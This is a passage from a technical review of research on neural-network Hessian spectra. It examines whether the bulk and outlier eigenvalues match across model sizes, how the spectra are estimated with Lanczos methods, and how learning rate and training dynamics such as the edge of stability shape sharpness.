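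Taken literally, this model predicts the opposite of the 2017 finding. From the smallest to the largest of the four networks, α rises from 8 to 56, which moves the upper edge of the bulk from 14.6 to 71.6 and the threshold from 3.8 to 8.5. Both rise because each new parameter adds a unit of variance while the number of nonzero eigenvalues stays at 1,000. So a direction with variance 6 would produce an outlier at 15.6 in the smallest network and none in the largest. If the variance per parameter falls in proportion to 1/M, however, the edge and the outliers approach constants as the network grows. The model is therefore compatible with either result, depending on how gradients scale with width.

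Its independence assumption also fails in a neural network. The derivative of an output with respect to a weight is the activity of the unit the connection leaves times a signal passed back from the unit it enters, so the derivatives for all weights entering a unit share a factor, as do those for all weights leaving it. Sagun and colleagues said they knew of no extension to correlated data. The more general theorem they cite, by Bloemendal and colleagues, allows several special directions but still assumes independent underlying entries. Arjevani adds that results for M and N tending to infinity cannot by themselves explain why very small networks already have the same bulk and outliers.

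### Do the outliers keep their size?

A wider version of the two-weight network shows that the rank argument limits the number of nonzero eigenvalues but not their size. With h hidden units, the output for input 1 is the sum of the products aⱼbⱼ. When the error is zero, the Hessian has 2h − 1 zero eigenvalues and one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals the sum of the squares of all the weights. This eigenvalue is the sharpness, and it can be anything from 2 upwards. If every weight equals 1/√h, it is 2 at every width.

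With the usual random initialization, however, the sum of squares grows with width. Each weight's variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs its unit receives, so each bⱼ has variance 1, each aⱼ has variance 1/h, and the sum of squares is about h + 1. Training with very small steps does not remove this dependence on width, because it leaves aⱼ² − bⱼ² unchanged for every hidden unit.

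Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, derived the general version for wide random networks. They studied the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a network's predictions respond to changes in its parameters. For squared error, it is the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix. As the width increases, the mean eigenvalue falls in proportion to 1/width and the largest grows in proportion to the width. In experiments on artificial data and MNIST, the learning rate above which training diverged fell with width roughly as the theory predicts. The 2019 paper extends the result to cross-entropy, with one large eigenvalue per output. The number of outliers therefore stays fixed while their size grows with width, so networks of different widths are similar neither by rank nor by fraction.

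This does not contradict the 2017 measurements. In the theory, every layer gets wider, including the input, but Sagun and colleagues widened only the hidden layer. If our linear network has 784 inputs of typical size 1 and h hidden units, its sharpness at initialization is about 784 + h. Going from 10 to 70 hidden units raises the sharpness from about 794 to 854, or by 8%. An increase that small would be hard to see in the 2017 plot.

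Rescaling the parameters can remove the growth altogether. Under the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parametrization, each weight is a trainable number, initialized with variance 1, divided by the square root of the number of inputs. The initial network computes the same kind of function as before, but a given change in a trainable number now changes the weight by less, so the measured curvature is lower. In the network with one input and h hidden units, the sharpness becomes about 2 at every width. Karakida and colleagues (2019) show that the mean and the largest eigenvalue become independent of width in general.

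The clearest theoretical support for the 2017 claim comes from *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2019), which uses this parametrization, keeps the dataset fixed and lets the width go to infinity. In this limit, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the remainder act on separate directions, so the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are those of the two matrices put together. For squared error, the eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix converge to values that depend only on the data and the type of network and stay the same throughout training. As the width grows, the remainder has more and smaller eigenvalues, and it goes to zero as the error does.

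In this account, each of the largest eigenvalues stays close to the eigenvalue of the same rank in a smaller model, and the added parameters add eigenvalues to the bulk. Jacot and colleagues checked their formulas on networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, using 256 shrunken MNIST images. Sums of powers of the eigenvalues, averaged over 250 runs, closely matched the predictions.

The result is weaker for cross-entropy, the loss Sagun and colleagues used. With this loss, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues change with the network's predictions. When Karakida and colleagues used it to train networks 2,000 units wide, the largest eigenvalue fell towards zero. Networks of different widths would therefore have the same large eigenvalues only if their predictions were equally confident.

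The theory also applies only when the weights move so little that the network's internal features stay fixed. Jacot and colleagues also considered a different scaling, which divides the output by the square root of the width and raises the learning rate to compensate. With this scaling, the features change during training, and the remainder dominates the first two moments of the spectrum at initialization. Their results for this case cover only initialization, not the end of training.

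Exact formulas for trained networks exist mainly in the linear case. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions and that neighbouring layers are balanced, meaning they share the same nonzero singular values and line up with each other. Under these assumptions, the sharpness at the least-squares solution depends on the inputs, the labels and the number of layers, but not on the width. For two layers, inputs scaled to variance 1 and a perfect fit, the sharpness is twice the square root of the largest class's share of the data. This gives 0.63 for ten equal classes and 1.41 when the largest class has half the examples.

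The paper also states that the number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the square of the smallest layer width, which would be 100 for a ten-class network with wide hidden layers. This limit seems to include only the dominant group in *Depth, Not Data* and to leave out the 7,740 smaller eigenvalues.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto tested their prediction about the effect of class imbalance by dropping their assumptions one at a time. The prediction still held with a standard, unbalanced initialization and, qualitatively, with tanh units, but it failed when the inputs were raw images. The formula is therefore unreliable for predicting the sharpness of a network trained on ordinary MNIST images, though it does show that sharpness can be independent of width.

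Large steps can produce balance even when the initialization does not. If the widened two-weight network is so wide that its initial sharpness, about h, exceeds the stability limit of 2/η, it must move to a flatter, more balanced solution or diverge. A shared step size can therefore make top eigenvalues similar at different widths.

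## Larger image classifiers, 2018 to 2022

The largest network in the 2017 size comparison had 55,660 parameters. Widely used image classifiers of the time had tens of millions, far too many to compute every eigenvalue. From 2018 on, researchers estimated the spectra of such classifiers instead. They mostly found a bulk near zero and about as many outliers as classes, as Sagun and colleagues had. But they compared datasets, architectures and training settings, and almost never trained one architecture at several sizes on the same data, so most of this work did not test the claim about size.

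### Estimating a spectrum from random vectors

*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (Papyan, 2018) and *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) applied stochastic Lanczos quadrature to full-size networks at about the same time. The method requires only Hessian-vector products.

1. Draw a random vector of length 1, with one entry per parameter. On average it has an equal share in the direction of every eigenvector.
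2. Multiply the vector by the Hessian, subtract the part of the result that lies along the vector itself, and rescale what is left to length 1. This gives a second vector. Continue in the same way, each time subtracting the parts along the two latest vectors. This is the Lanczos recurrence.
3. After m steps, write the subtracted components along each latest vector on the diagonal of an m-by-m matrix, and the lengths before rescaling next to the diagonal. All other entries are zero, so the matrix is tridiagonal.
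4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this small matrix. Each eigenvalue is a point on the curvature axis. The square of the first entry of its eigenvector estimates the proportion of the Hessian's eigenvalues near that point.
5. Replace each point by a narrow Gaussian bump whose area is that proportion, add up the bumps, and average the curves from several random vectors.

For the loss with curvatures 20 and 1, multiplying the starting vector (1, 1)/√2 by the Hessian gives (20, 1)/√2, whose component along the starting vector is 10.5. Subtracting that component leaves (9.5, −9.5)/√2, which has length 9.5. One more step completes the small matrix, with rows (10.5, 9.5) and (9.5, 10.5). Its eigenvalues are 20 and 1, each with a proportion of one half, which is the correct spectrum.

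The answer is exact here because there are as many steps as parameters. Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 steps for networks with more than ten million parameters, so most of the 90 points must each represent a great many eigenvalues. They checked the method on 1,000 MNIST images and a network small enough for an exact calculation, with 20 hidden units and 15,910 parameters. With ten random vectors, the area between the estimated and exact smoothed curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve.

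That test network could almost be a fifth network in the 2017 size comparison, between those with 10 and 30 hidden units. But its outlier eigenvalues ranged from about 0.4 to 10, while the axis of the 2017 plot ends at 0.08. The architecture and the amount of data are the same, so the difference probably comes from training or from how the pixels were scaled. Comparing the top eigenvalues of a small network in one paper with those of a large network in another would therefore be a mistake.

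### What the estimate cannot resolve

The smoothing hides detail near zero because eigenvalues much closer together than the width of a bump merge. Ghorbani and colleagues used bumps with a standard deviation of about 0.003, which is about 45 times the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalues in the 2017 size comparison (about −0.00007). At these settings, the method could not have reproduced the finding that the negative eigenvalues match by fraction across model sizes.

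The points themselves are unreliable near zero, so narrower bumps would not solve the problem. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, tried to estimate the proportion of zero eigenvalues from the point nearest zero, but the estimate dropped sharply at several moments in training. They concluded that the method had split the eigenvalues near zero between several points, and they merged the two points nearest zero to compensate. Papyan estimated the spectrum on a logarithmic scale to see the small eigenvalues better, which took 2,048 steps instead of 128. Even that was too few for one plot, which had a false gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

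The Lanczos vectors should stay perpendicular, but rounding errors gradually make them lose this property. Ghorbani and colleagues corrected this at every step, which meant storing 90 vectors, each as long as the parameter list. Papyan skipped the correction and stored only three, so the computation fitted on a single graphics processor, but it produced "ghost" eigenvalues, which are extra copies of true ones.

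The method locates isolated outliers well but does not count them reliably. In a network with 28 million parameters, one eigenvalue makes up 0.000000036 of the spectrum, and an estimate of that proportion from a single random vector has a standard deviation 1.4 times the true value. Papyan therefore computed the top eigenvalues separately, one for each class, and removed them before estimating the bulk.

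### Bulk and outliers at 28 million parameters

Papyan's main network was VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million parameters. Papyan trained it separately on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. In all three cases, the spectrum had a bulk near zero and about ten outliers.

Papyan tested the bulk-and-outlier picture on only one size of VGG11, but the number of outliers still gives indirect evidence about the effect of model size. The smallest 2017 network also had ten classes, in its case digits, and had 7,960 parameters. If the number of outliers grew in proportion to the number of parameters, ten outliers in that network would become about 35,000 in VGG11. The architectures and training differ too much to show whether the outlier eigenvalues stay the same size as models grow.

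Papyan also estimated the spectra of the two parts of the Hessian separately. The outliers appeared in the Gauss-Newton matrix, at about the same positions as in the full Hessian, and were absent from the remainder. Most of the bulk came from the remainder. Papyan found that the remainder was never negligible, which conflicts with the 2017 explanation, where it is negligible late in training. In some runs, the Gauss-Newton matrix was the negligible part.

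The remainder's eigenvalues were almost symmetric about zero, and their density fell off roughly as a power of their absolute value, unlike the Marchenko-Pastur law, which has a sharp upper edge. For one network, measured on MNIST test images, a fit to the ordinary spectrum gave a density proportional to |λ|^(−2.7), and a fit to the logarithmic spectrum gave |λ|^(−2.2). Both fits had an R² of 0.99, so even a good fit can leave the exponent uncertain by at least 0.5. A bulk with such heavy tails has no natural edge, so it is harder to tell where the outliers begin.

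Ghorbani and colleagues used more data. They studied residual networks (ResNets), which have connections that skip layers, and versions of VGG on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Their largest model was Inception V3, with 27 million parameters, for which the 90 steps took about three days.

The observation that nearly all eigenvalues lie near zero held in every network tested, with more than 99.99% of them in the bulk. This percentage is too coarse to compare sizes, because the remaining 0.01% could be up to 46 eigenvalues in the ResNet-32, which has 460,000 parameters, and up to 1,100 in the ResNet-18, which has 11 million.

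The observation that negative eigenvalues are much smaller than positive ones held on CIFAR-10 but not clearly on ImageNet. Ghorbani and colleagues used the estimated eigenvalue density to add up the squares of the eigenvalues on each side of zero. On CIFAR-10, the sum was 0.025 for negative eigenvalues and 0.179 for positive ones. On ImageNet, the sums were 0.025 and 0.036, and the sums of absolute values were nearly equal, at 0.434 and 0.449.

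Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the 2017 result was an artifact of tiny datasets, which a network can fit almost perfectly. This is plausible because negative eigenvalues can come only from the remainder, which is weighted by how far the predictions are from the labels. For the same reason, a larger network might have smaller negative eigenvalues on ImageNet because it fits the images better. They did not test this. Their ResNet-32 and ResNet-18 differ in architecture, data and training as well as in size.

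### Batch normalization and the outliers

A classifier's architecture can affect whether it has prominent outliers. Batch normalization is a common component that shifts and rescales each unit's values to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch. Ghorbani and colleagues removed it from networks that had it and added it to networks that did not. The largest eigenvalues lay much closer to the bulk in networks with batch normalization than in those without it, where they were far outside the bulk. This held for ResNet-32 and VGG on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

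To measure this, they divided the largest eigenvalue by the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. If there are K − 1 outliers, the K-th eigenvalue belongs to the bulk, so the ratio is large. The ratio was consistently larger in the ResNet-32 without batch normalization.

They then changed only how batch normalization computes its means and variances, using the whole dataset instead of the current batch. The outliers came back and training became much slower, but the largest eigenvalue was about the same in both versions. Two networks can therefore have equal sharpness but differ in their other large eigenvalues, so a match in sharpness is weak evidence that their spectra are similar rank by rank.

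Batch normalization also makes the absolute size of eigenvalues partly arbitrary. Doubling all the weights that feed into normalized units doesn't change the function the network computes, because the normalization cancels the change, but it reduces the curvature with respect to those weights to a quarter. If wider networks end training with larger or smaller weights, their eigenvalues will differ for this reason alone.

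It is unclear how to reconcile these results with Papyan's, since the VGG11 with about ten outliers also had batch normalization. The two groups may have treated the batch statistics differently when computing the Hessian. Papyan also looked for the top ten eigenvalues directly, which may have picked up outliers that batch normalization had moved closer to the bulk but that were still separate from it.

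### Outliers from class averages

Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, explained why ten classes produce only about ten outliers when ten logits allow up to 90. The 2017 explanation had not accounted for this difference.

The Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy is the sum of δδᵀ over the possible labels, averaged over the training examples. Each pair of a training example and a possible label has its own vector δ. This vector is the square root of the label's probability times the difference between the derivative of that label's logit with respect to all the parameters and the average of these derivatives over all labels, weighted by the network's probabilities.

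If a group of these vectors has mean μ, the average of δδᵀ over the group is μμᵀ plus the group's covariance. The only nonzero eigenvalue of μμᵀ is |μ|², so a group with a large mean produces a large eigenvalue.

Grouping the vectors by true class and possible label gives 100 groups for ten classes. Papyan found that in trained networks, the group means for the correct labels were close to zero. For each true class, the means for the nine wrong labels lay close together and acted almost like a single vector, which leaves ten large eigenvalues.

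Papyan predicted these eigenvalues by averaging the vectors for each class and computing the eigenvalues of a ten-by-ten matrix of inner products. The predictions were slightly below the measured outliers of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Papyan tested them on three architectures, three datasets and 20 training-set sizes, from 10 to 5,000 images per class.

Early in training, the group means clustered by possible label instead of by true class. On ImageNet, they switched to clustering by true class at around epoch 10 for VGG16 and epoch 18 for ResNet50, out of 350 epochs (passes through the training data). Karakida and colleagues had found one outlier per output in untrained networks, so a network with ten outputs may have ten outliers throughout training even though their cause changes.

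In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) tested the account by subtracting one component at a time from the Gauss-Newton matrix of a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10. The ten outliers disappeared when Papyan subtracted the part due to the class means. Subtracting the differences between the labels within each class removed a small separate group of eigenvalues, and subtracting the variation between examples removed the main bulk.

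In this picture, the spectrum for C classes has one especially large outlier due to the overall mean, C − 1 further outliers due to differences between classes, and about C² smaller eigenvalues. In the paper's diagram, these smaller eigenvalues lie between the outliers and the main bulk, but in the VGG11 experiment they lay below the main bulk, where an ordinary plot would not show them.

None of these counts depends on the number of parameters, so the account gives a good reason to expect that widening a classifier will not change the number of outliers. It gives no such reason for their size, because |μ|² is a sum over all the parameters and stays constant only if the individual terms shrink as the network grows.

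Papyan's experiments varied the architecture, the data and the length of training, but not the size of a given architecture. Testing different sizes with the same method would take fairly little compute, since one could compare the ten class averages at each width without computing any eigenvalues of the full matrix.

### Power laws

In *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) described the spectrum with a single curve instead of separate groups. They plotted the largest eigenvalues of trained networks against their rank on logarithmic axes. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the top 6,000 eigenvalues fell close to a straight line, though about ten outliers deviated slightly from it. Untrained networks did not produce a straight line.

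Such a line is the mark of a power law, and its steepness is the exponent, s. Xie and colleagues usually estimated s from the top 1,000 eigenvalues. They then computed the largest difference between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, and accepted the power law if this was below 0.043. (The text states the rule backwards, but the tables apply it correctly.)

This test is lenient because the cutoff is meant for a curve chosen in advance, but the exponent was estimated from the same eigenvalues, which makes a close match more likely. Passing also means only that the data did not rule out a power law.

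| Network | Data | Eigenvalues tested | Exponent s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer fully connected | MNIST | 1,000 | 0.83 |
| Four-layer fully connected | MNIST | 1,000 | 0.83 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 1,000 | 1.01 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 1.03 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 1.10 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.87 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.77 |

The exponents are all fairly close to 1, but the differences between architectures are hard to interpret because training choices can change the exponent as much as architecture does. On CIFAR-10, changing LeNet's optimizer raised the exponent from 1.03 to as high as 1.36. On MNIST, increasing the batch size from 128 to 640 raised it from 1.01 to 1.19, and at 768 the power law failed the test. The ResNet18 exponents are also uncertain by about 0.1, because memory limits restricted the computation to 50 eigenvalues.

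Xie and colleagues did vary size in one experiment. They trained two-layer networks of six widths on MNIST.

| Width | Distance from fitted power law | Accepted? | Exponent s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.149 | no | |
| 20 | 0.185 | no | |
| 30 | 0.066 | no | |
| 50 | 0.019 | yes | 0.88 |
| 70 | 0.038 | yes | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.011 | yes | 0.83 |

They concluded that a power law requires a large enough network, but the small networks may have failed the test because it treated them differently. If "two-layer" means one hidden layer, the top 1,000 eigenvalues are 12.6% of the spectrum at width 10 and 1.3% at width 100. The fit would then extend much further into the bulk of the narrow network's spectrum, and could fail there even if the leading eigenvalues were the same at both widths.

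From width 50 upwards, the results give some support to the idea that the spectra have a similar form across sizes, over a twofold range of sizes and with exponents that vary by about 0.1. The slope is the same whether the spectra match by rank or by fraction, so the results cannot distinguish between the two. The heights of the lines could, because if the spectra matched by fraction, going from width 50 to 100 would raise the eigenvalue at each rank by about 78%. However, the paper's tables list only the slopes.

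The fit is also least accurate for the outliers, the ten or so eigenvalues that deviate from the line, and these are where the 2017 claim is most specific. Xie and colleagues derive the power law by maximizing a weighted sum of two entropies, one for the distribution of eigenvalues and one for the volume of the region around the minimum. The exponent depends on the relative weight of the two, which the derivation does not specify, so the theory does not predict how the spectrum changes with model size.

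### Measuring on too few examples

A Hessian is an average over examples, and Hessian-vector products on a large dataset take a lot of compute, so researchers might estimate the spectrum from a small sample. Granziol and colleagues showed that using a small sample makes the spectrum wider.

The Hessian on a sample of B examples can be modeled as the Hessian on the full dataset plus a random matrix of sampling errors. When B is a small part of the dataset, the entries of the random matrix have variance σ²/B, where σ² measures how much the Hessian's entries vary from example to example. For a network with P parameters, define w = σ√(P/B). If the entries are not too strongly dependent on each other and the full Hessian has low rank, the sampling errors produce a bulk of eigenvalues that extends from −2w to 2w. An eigenvalue λ of the full Hessian that is larger than w appears at λ + w²/λ. A positive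 eigenvalue smaller than w can't be distinguished from the bulk.

Suppose the full Hessian has outliers at 10 and 4, and w is 5. The first outlier appears at 12.5, so the measured sharpness is 25% too high. The second is hidden in the bulk, which extends to 10, so only one outlier is visible. With four times as many examples, w falls to 2.5, the bulk ends at 5, and both outliers are visible, at 10.6 and 5.6.

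Granziol and colleagues found the same pattern in VGG-16, a network with 15 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-100. When they measured the Hessian on 128 images instead of all 45,000 training images, the bulk was wider and the largest eigenvalues were clearly larger. The theory predicted the average largest eigenvalue to within one standard deviation, although the results varied considerably between batches. The discrepancy grew late in training, when curvature varied more between examples.

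The formula for w includes the number of parameters, P, so sampling error can look like an effect of model size. The largest network in the 2017 comparison has seven times as many parameters as the smallest. Measured on the same small batch, its noise bulk would be 2.6 times as wide if σ were the same for both networks, and equally wide if σ² were proportional to 1/P. Since we don't know in advance how σ changes with P, it is safest to use the whole training set, as Sagun and colleagues did. When that takes too much compute, measuring each network on two sample sizes at least shows whether the eigenvalues still change with sample size.

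The number of training examples has a separate effect because it changes the network itself. Papyan retrained VGG11 on different amounts of data. With more images per class, the main bulk of the Gauss-Newton matrix's spectrum and the group of about C² eigenvalues moved closer together, while the distance between the class outliers and the main bulk hardly changed. Xie and colleagues trained LeNet on parts of MNIST and measured every Hessian on the same test images. With 600 training images, the spectrum failed the power-law test. With 1,000 the exponent was 0.89, and with 6,000 it was 1.00. If larger networks are also trained on more data, comparing their spectra with those of smaller networks mixes the effects of size and data.

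## How the spectrum changes during training, and the role of the learning rate

Two networks may end training with the same top eigenvalues because of the data or because of the optimizer. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η often drives the largest eigenvalue up to about 2/η and keeps it there, whatever the size of the network. The four networks in the 2017 size comparison were trained with the same learning rate, which could therefore explain part of the result.

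### From random weights to a trained network

Many of the eigenvalues already lie near zero at random starting points, as Sagun and colleagues found, and more gather there during training.

The outliers that reflect the task emerge during training. *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks* (2023) tracks them in an XOR task, where points from four clusters carry only two labels. Four outliers separate from the bulk, one per cluster. On MNIST, however, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that the number of outliers matched the number of labels. When they relabeled the ten digits as even or odd, the trained network had two large eigenvalues instead of ten. A network trained on the original ten labels, shuffled at random among the images, still had ten.

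The 2017 cluster experiment had left open whether clusters or labels set the number of outliers. The MNIST results favour labels, but the XOR result suggests that clusters can matter too. (The XOR study examines the Hessian's blocks for individual layers, which may account for the difference.)

The sharpness usually dips briefly and then rises for a long time. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening, and it can be very large. In a VGG without batch normalization, trained with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 0.64 to 2,462 by the time training accuracy reached 37%. In a ResNet, it rose from 1.07 to 761 by 43% accuracy.

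With cross-entropy loss, the top Hessian eigenvalue often falls after it rises. Gur-Ari and colleagues tracked it in a small network trained on MNIST and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In both, it grew, stayed large while the network was learning, and then decayed. In the ResNet-18, the decay began around step 10,000, at about the time the loss and accuracy levelled off.

Cohen and colleagues traced this fall to the second derivative of the two-class loss, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. This factor shrinks ninefold as p goes from 0.9 to 0.99. In a network that distinguished airplanes from automobiles, they also computed the top eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix without this factor, and it kept rising while the sharpness fell. The late fall therefore comes from the network's growing confidence. Squared error does not produce it because its second derivative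 is constant.

### Does learning happen in the steep directions?

Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured how much of the gradient lies along the outlier eigenvectors. For a task with k classes, they computed the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the subspace spanned by the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The share started small and quickly grew to nearly 1 in fully connected networks, a convolutional network and a ResNet-18. This subspace changed little after roughly the first hundred steps, while the subspace of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

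Eigenvectors take a lot of compute to find, so for a wider range of cases they used the overlap between the gradient g and the product Hg, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

| Data | Network and training | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, learning rate 0.01 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | fully connected, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional, Adam optimizer | 0.89 |
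| Noisy sine curve | fully connected, regression | 0.99 |

They estimate that a random vector within the top subspace has an overlap of about 0.87, while a random vector in the whole parameter space has almost none. But a high overlap is not conclusive, because any eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, even one from the bulk, has an overlap of 1. The direct measurements of the gradient's share are better evidence.

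Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly in this small subspace, but warned that restricting the updates to it might change the course of training. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) projected each SGD update onto the top subspace, and the training loss stopped falling. They saw similar behaviour with large learning rates, momentum and adaptive optimizers. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports the same failure. It also reports that when SGD kept only the part of each update outside the top subspace, the training loss followed the same course as with ordinary SGD.

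The two-parameter loss ½(20x² + y²) shows how the gradient can point mostly in a direction that contributes little to progress. At x = 0.1 and y = 1, the gradient is (2, 1), so 80% of its squared length lies along the steep direction, x. But y contributes 0.5 of the total loss of 0.6, so updates along x alone can remove at most a sixth of the loss.

Ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate would soon shrink x and end the imbalance. But noise from small batches keeps pushing x away from zero, as do oscillations when the learning rate is large. *DOME* (2025) treats the steep directions as a nuisance that small batches create. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives conditions on the step size under which a step along the steep directions raises the loss, even though the gradient lies mostly along them.

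The steep directions still matter for stability. *BSFA* (2025) rescales the steep and bulk parts of each update separately. The speed of convergence depended markedly on the size of the bulk part and hardly at all on the size of the steep part, though shrinking the steep part made training smoother. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds a similar division when several workers train copies of a network and periodically average them. If the outliers match across model sizes, we therefore learn more about which learning rates are stable than about how the networks reduce their loss.

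### Where the threshold 2/η comes from

On the quadratic loss ½λx², the gradient is λx, so each step replaces x by x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x. The parameter shrinks towards the minimum only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means λ < 2/η.

With η = 0.1, the threshold is 20. At λ = 19, the factor per step is −0.9, and after 50 steps only 0.5% of the initial distance remains. At λ = 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance has grown 117-fold.

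Momentum, which carries over a fraction β of the previous step, changes the sharpness threshold. For the standard form, Polyak momentum, Cohen and colleagues give the threshold as (2 + 2β)/η, which is 38 when η = 0.1 and β = 0.9. Nesterov momentum has a lower threshold, about 13.6 at the same settings. Two networks trained with the same learning rate but different momentum can therefore have different limits on their sharpness.

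### Training at the edge of stability

A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and crossing the threshold does not usually make training diverge. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images at every step. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached the threshold of 200. The parameters then began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. On a quadratic, the oscillations would have kept growing, but here the loss began falling again, with frequent small increases, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

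A quadratic approximation leaves out the property of the loss that stops the divergence. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Damian and colleagues with proving that third-order terms in the loss create a feedback loop that lowers the sharpness when it is near 2/η. In the paper's example, a three-layer network trained with η = 0.5, the sharpness levels off near 2/η = 4.

Cohen and colleagues also showed that the learning rate limits the sharpness. They trained a network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the learning rate to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped when it reached the new threshold of 300.

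They found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with both squared error and cross-entropy. They also found it in deep linear networks, a small transformer trained on text, and standard VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. The VGG whose sharpness rose to 2,227.6 with extremely small steps would have needed at least 16,622 steps to stay below the threshold throughout training. At η = 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, it finished training in 329 steps. The learning rate alone can therefore change the sharpness of one architecture on one dataset by a factor of more than 100.

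### What happens as networks get wider

To study width without interference from the threshold, Cohen and colleagues used a numerical method that approximates training with infinitely small steps. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 tanh units each, for a total of roughly 100,000 to 4.2 million parameters. They trained every width from five random starting points on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with cross-entropy.

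Wider networks reached a lower peak sharpness on average under both the standard and NTK parametrizations, although the trend between 512 and 1,024 units was unclear under the standard one. Sharpness also rose less in shallower networks and on smaller datasets.

With the data fixed, the top eigenvalue still changed with width, which counts against a strict reading of the 2017 claim. But the experiment measured only the largest eigenvalue, and compared its peak values rather than its values at the end of training. The result may also not hold for other architectures. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that VGG and ResNet classifiers sharpen dramatically at ordinary widths, so either the trend does not hold for them or those widths still count as narrow. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) leaves width out of its list of key factors because the findings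 conflict. Other rules for scaling weights and learning rates with width can also change how the top eigenvalue depends on width.

A shared learning rate can hide a trend of this kind. Suppose three networks would peak at sharpnesses of 100, 60 and 30 if the learning rate did not limit them. At η = 0.1, all three would level off near 20. At η = 0.04, where the threshold is 50, the first two would level off near 50 and the third would peak at 30.

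### Did the shared step size equalize the 2017 spectra?

Something similar could have happened in the 2017 comparison. We don't know the step size η, so we can't compare the measured eigenvalues with the threshold 2/η directly, but the plot allows a rough check. The highest mark on its vertical axis is 0.08, and the threshold would be that low only if η were about 25. Gur-Ari and colleagues used 0.1 by default, which gives a threshold of 20. Unless Sagun and colleagues used a very unusual step size or scaled the loss, their four networks ended training far below the threshold.

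With cross-entropy, all four networks might still have reached the threshold earlier in training and then become flatter as they grew more confident. This is less likely because the networks had one hidden layer and trained on 1,000 images from an easy dataset. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness may rise only a little in shallow networks and on small or easy datasets.

But the late fall alone can make top eigenvalues equal, without any threshold. Suppose a network with a single logit z already classifies an example correctly with high confidence. The loss and its second derivative with respect to z are then both about e^(−z). Let K be the squared length of the gradient of z with respect to the parameters, and treat it as constant.

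1. Leaving out the remainder, the top eigenvalue is about Ke^(−z).
2. Each step of gradient descent raises z by about ηKe^(−z), so e^z grows by about ηK per step.
3. After t steps, e^z is about ηKt, and the top eigenvalue is about K/(ηKt) = 1/(ηt).

K cancels out because a wider network may have larger gradients, but it then becomes confident faster. Gur-Ari and colleagues' exact solution for a linear classifier with two classes also has two top eigenvalues of 1/(ηt) late in training. The four networks in the 2017 paper shared η and t, and they trained well past the point where the loss stopped falling noticeably. This calculation would therefore lead us to expect similar top eigenvalues, even if the networks' output gradients differed in size. In a real network, K changes during training and the examples differ, so the formula gives a tendency rather than a precise value.

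Neither explanation covers the whole result. The threshold acts only on eigenvalues that reach it. Cohen and colleagues tracked the top six eigenvalues. With squared error, all six levelled off just above 2/η, but with cross-entropy some levelled off below it. The 2017 plot compares 120 eigenvalues, and the threshold does not directly affect the hundredth or the number of outliers. The 1/(ηt) effect probably extends to about one eigenvalue per class. How much these limits help the 2017 claim depends on how well the four curves agree beyond the first ten or so eigenvalues, which is hard to judge on a linear axis.

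One could separate the explanations by training the 70-unit network with a quarter of the 10-unit network's step size and four times as many steps. Squared error is the better loss for this test because the top eigenvalues don't fall late in training, which could erase a difference. The wider network's top eigenvalues should be about four times as large if the threshold determines them, but the two spectra should still match if the data determine them.

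For cross-entropy, one should also compare the networks at equal training loss instead of after equal numbers of steps. In the calculation above, equal loss means equal e^(−z), so any difference in K would show up in the eigenvalues. Repeating both tests from several random starting points would show whether the match is more than chance, and plotting the results on a logarithmic axis would show how far down the ranking it extends.

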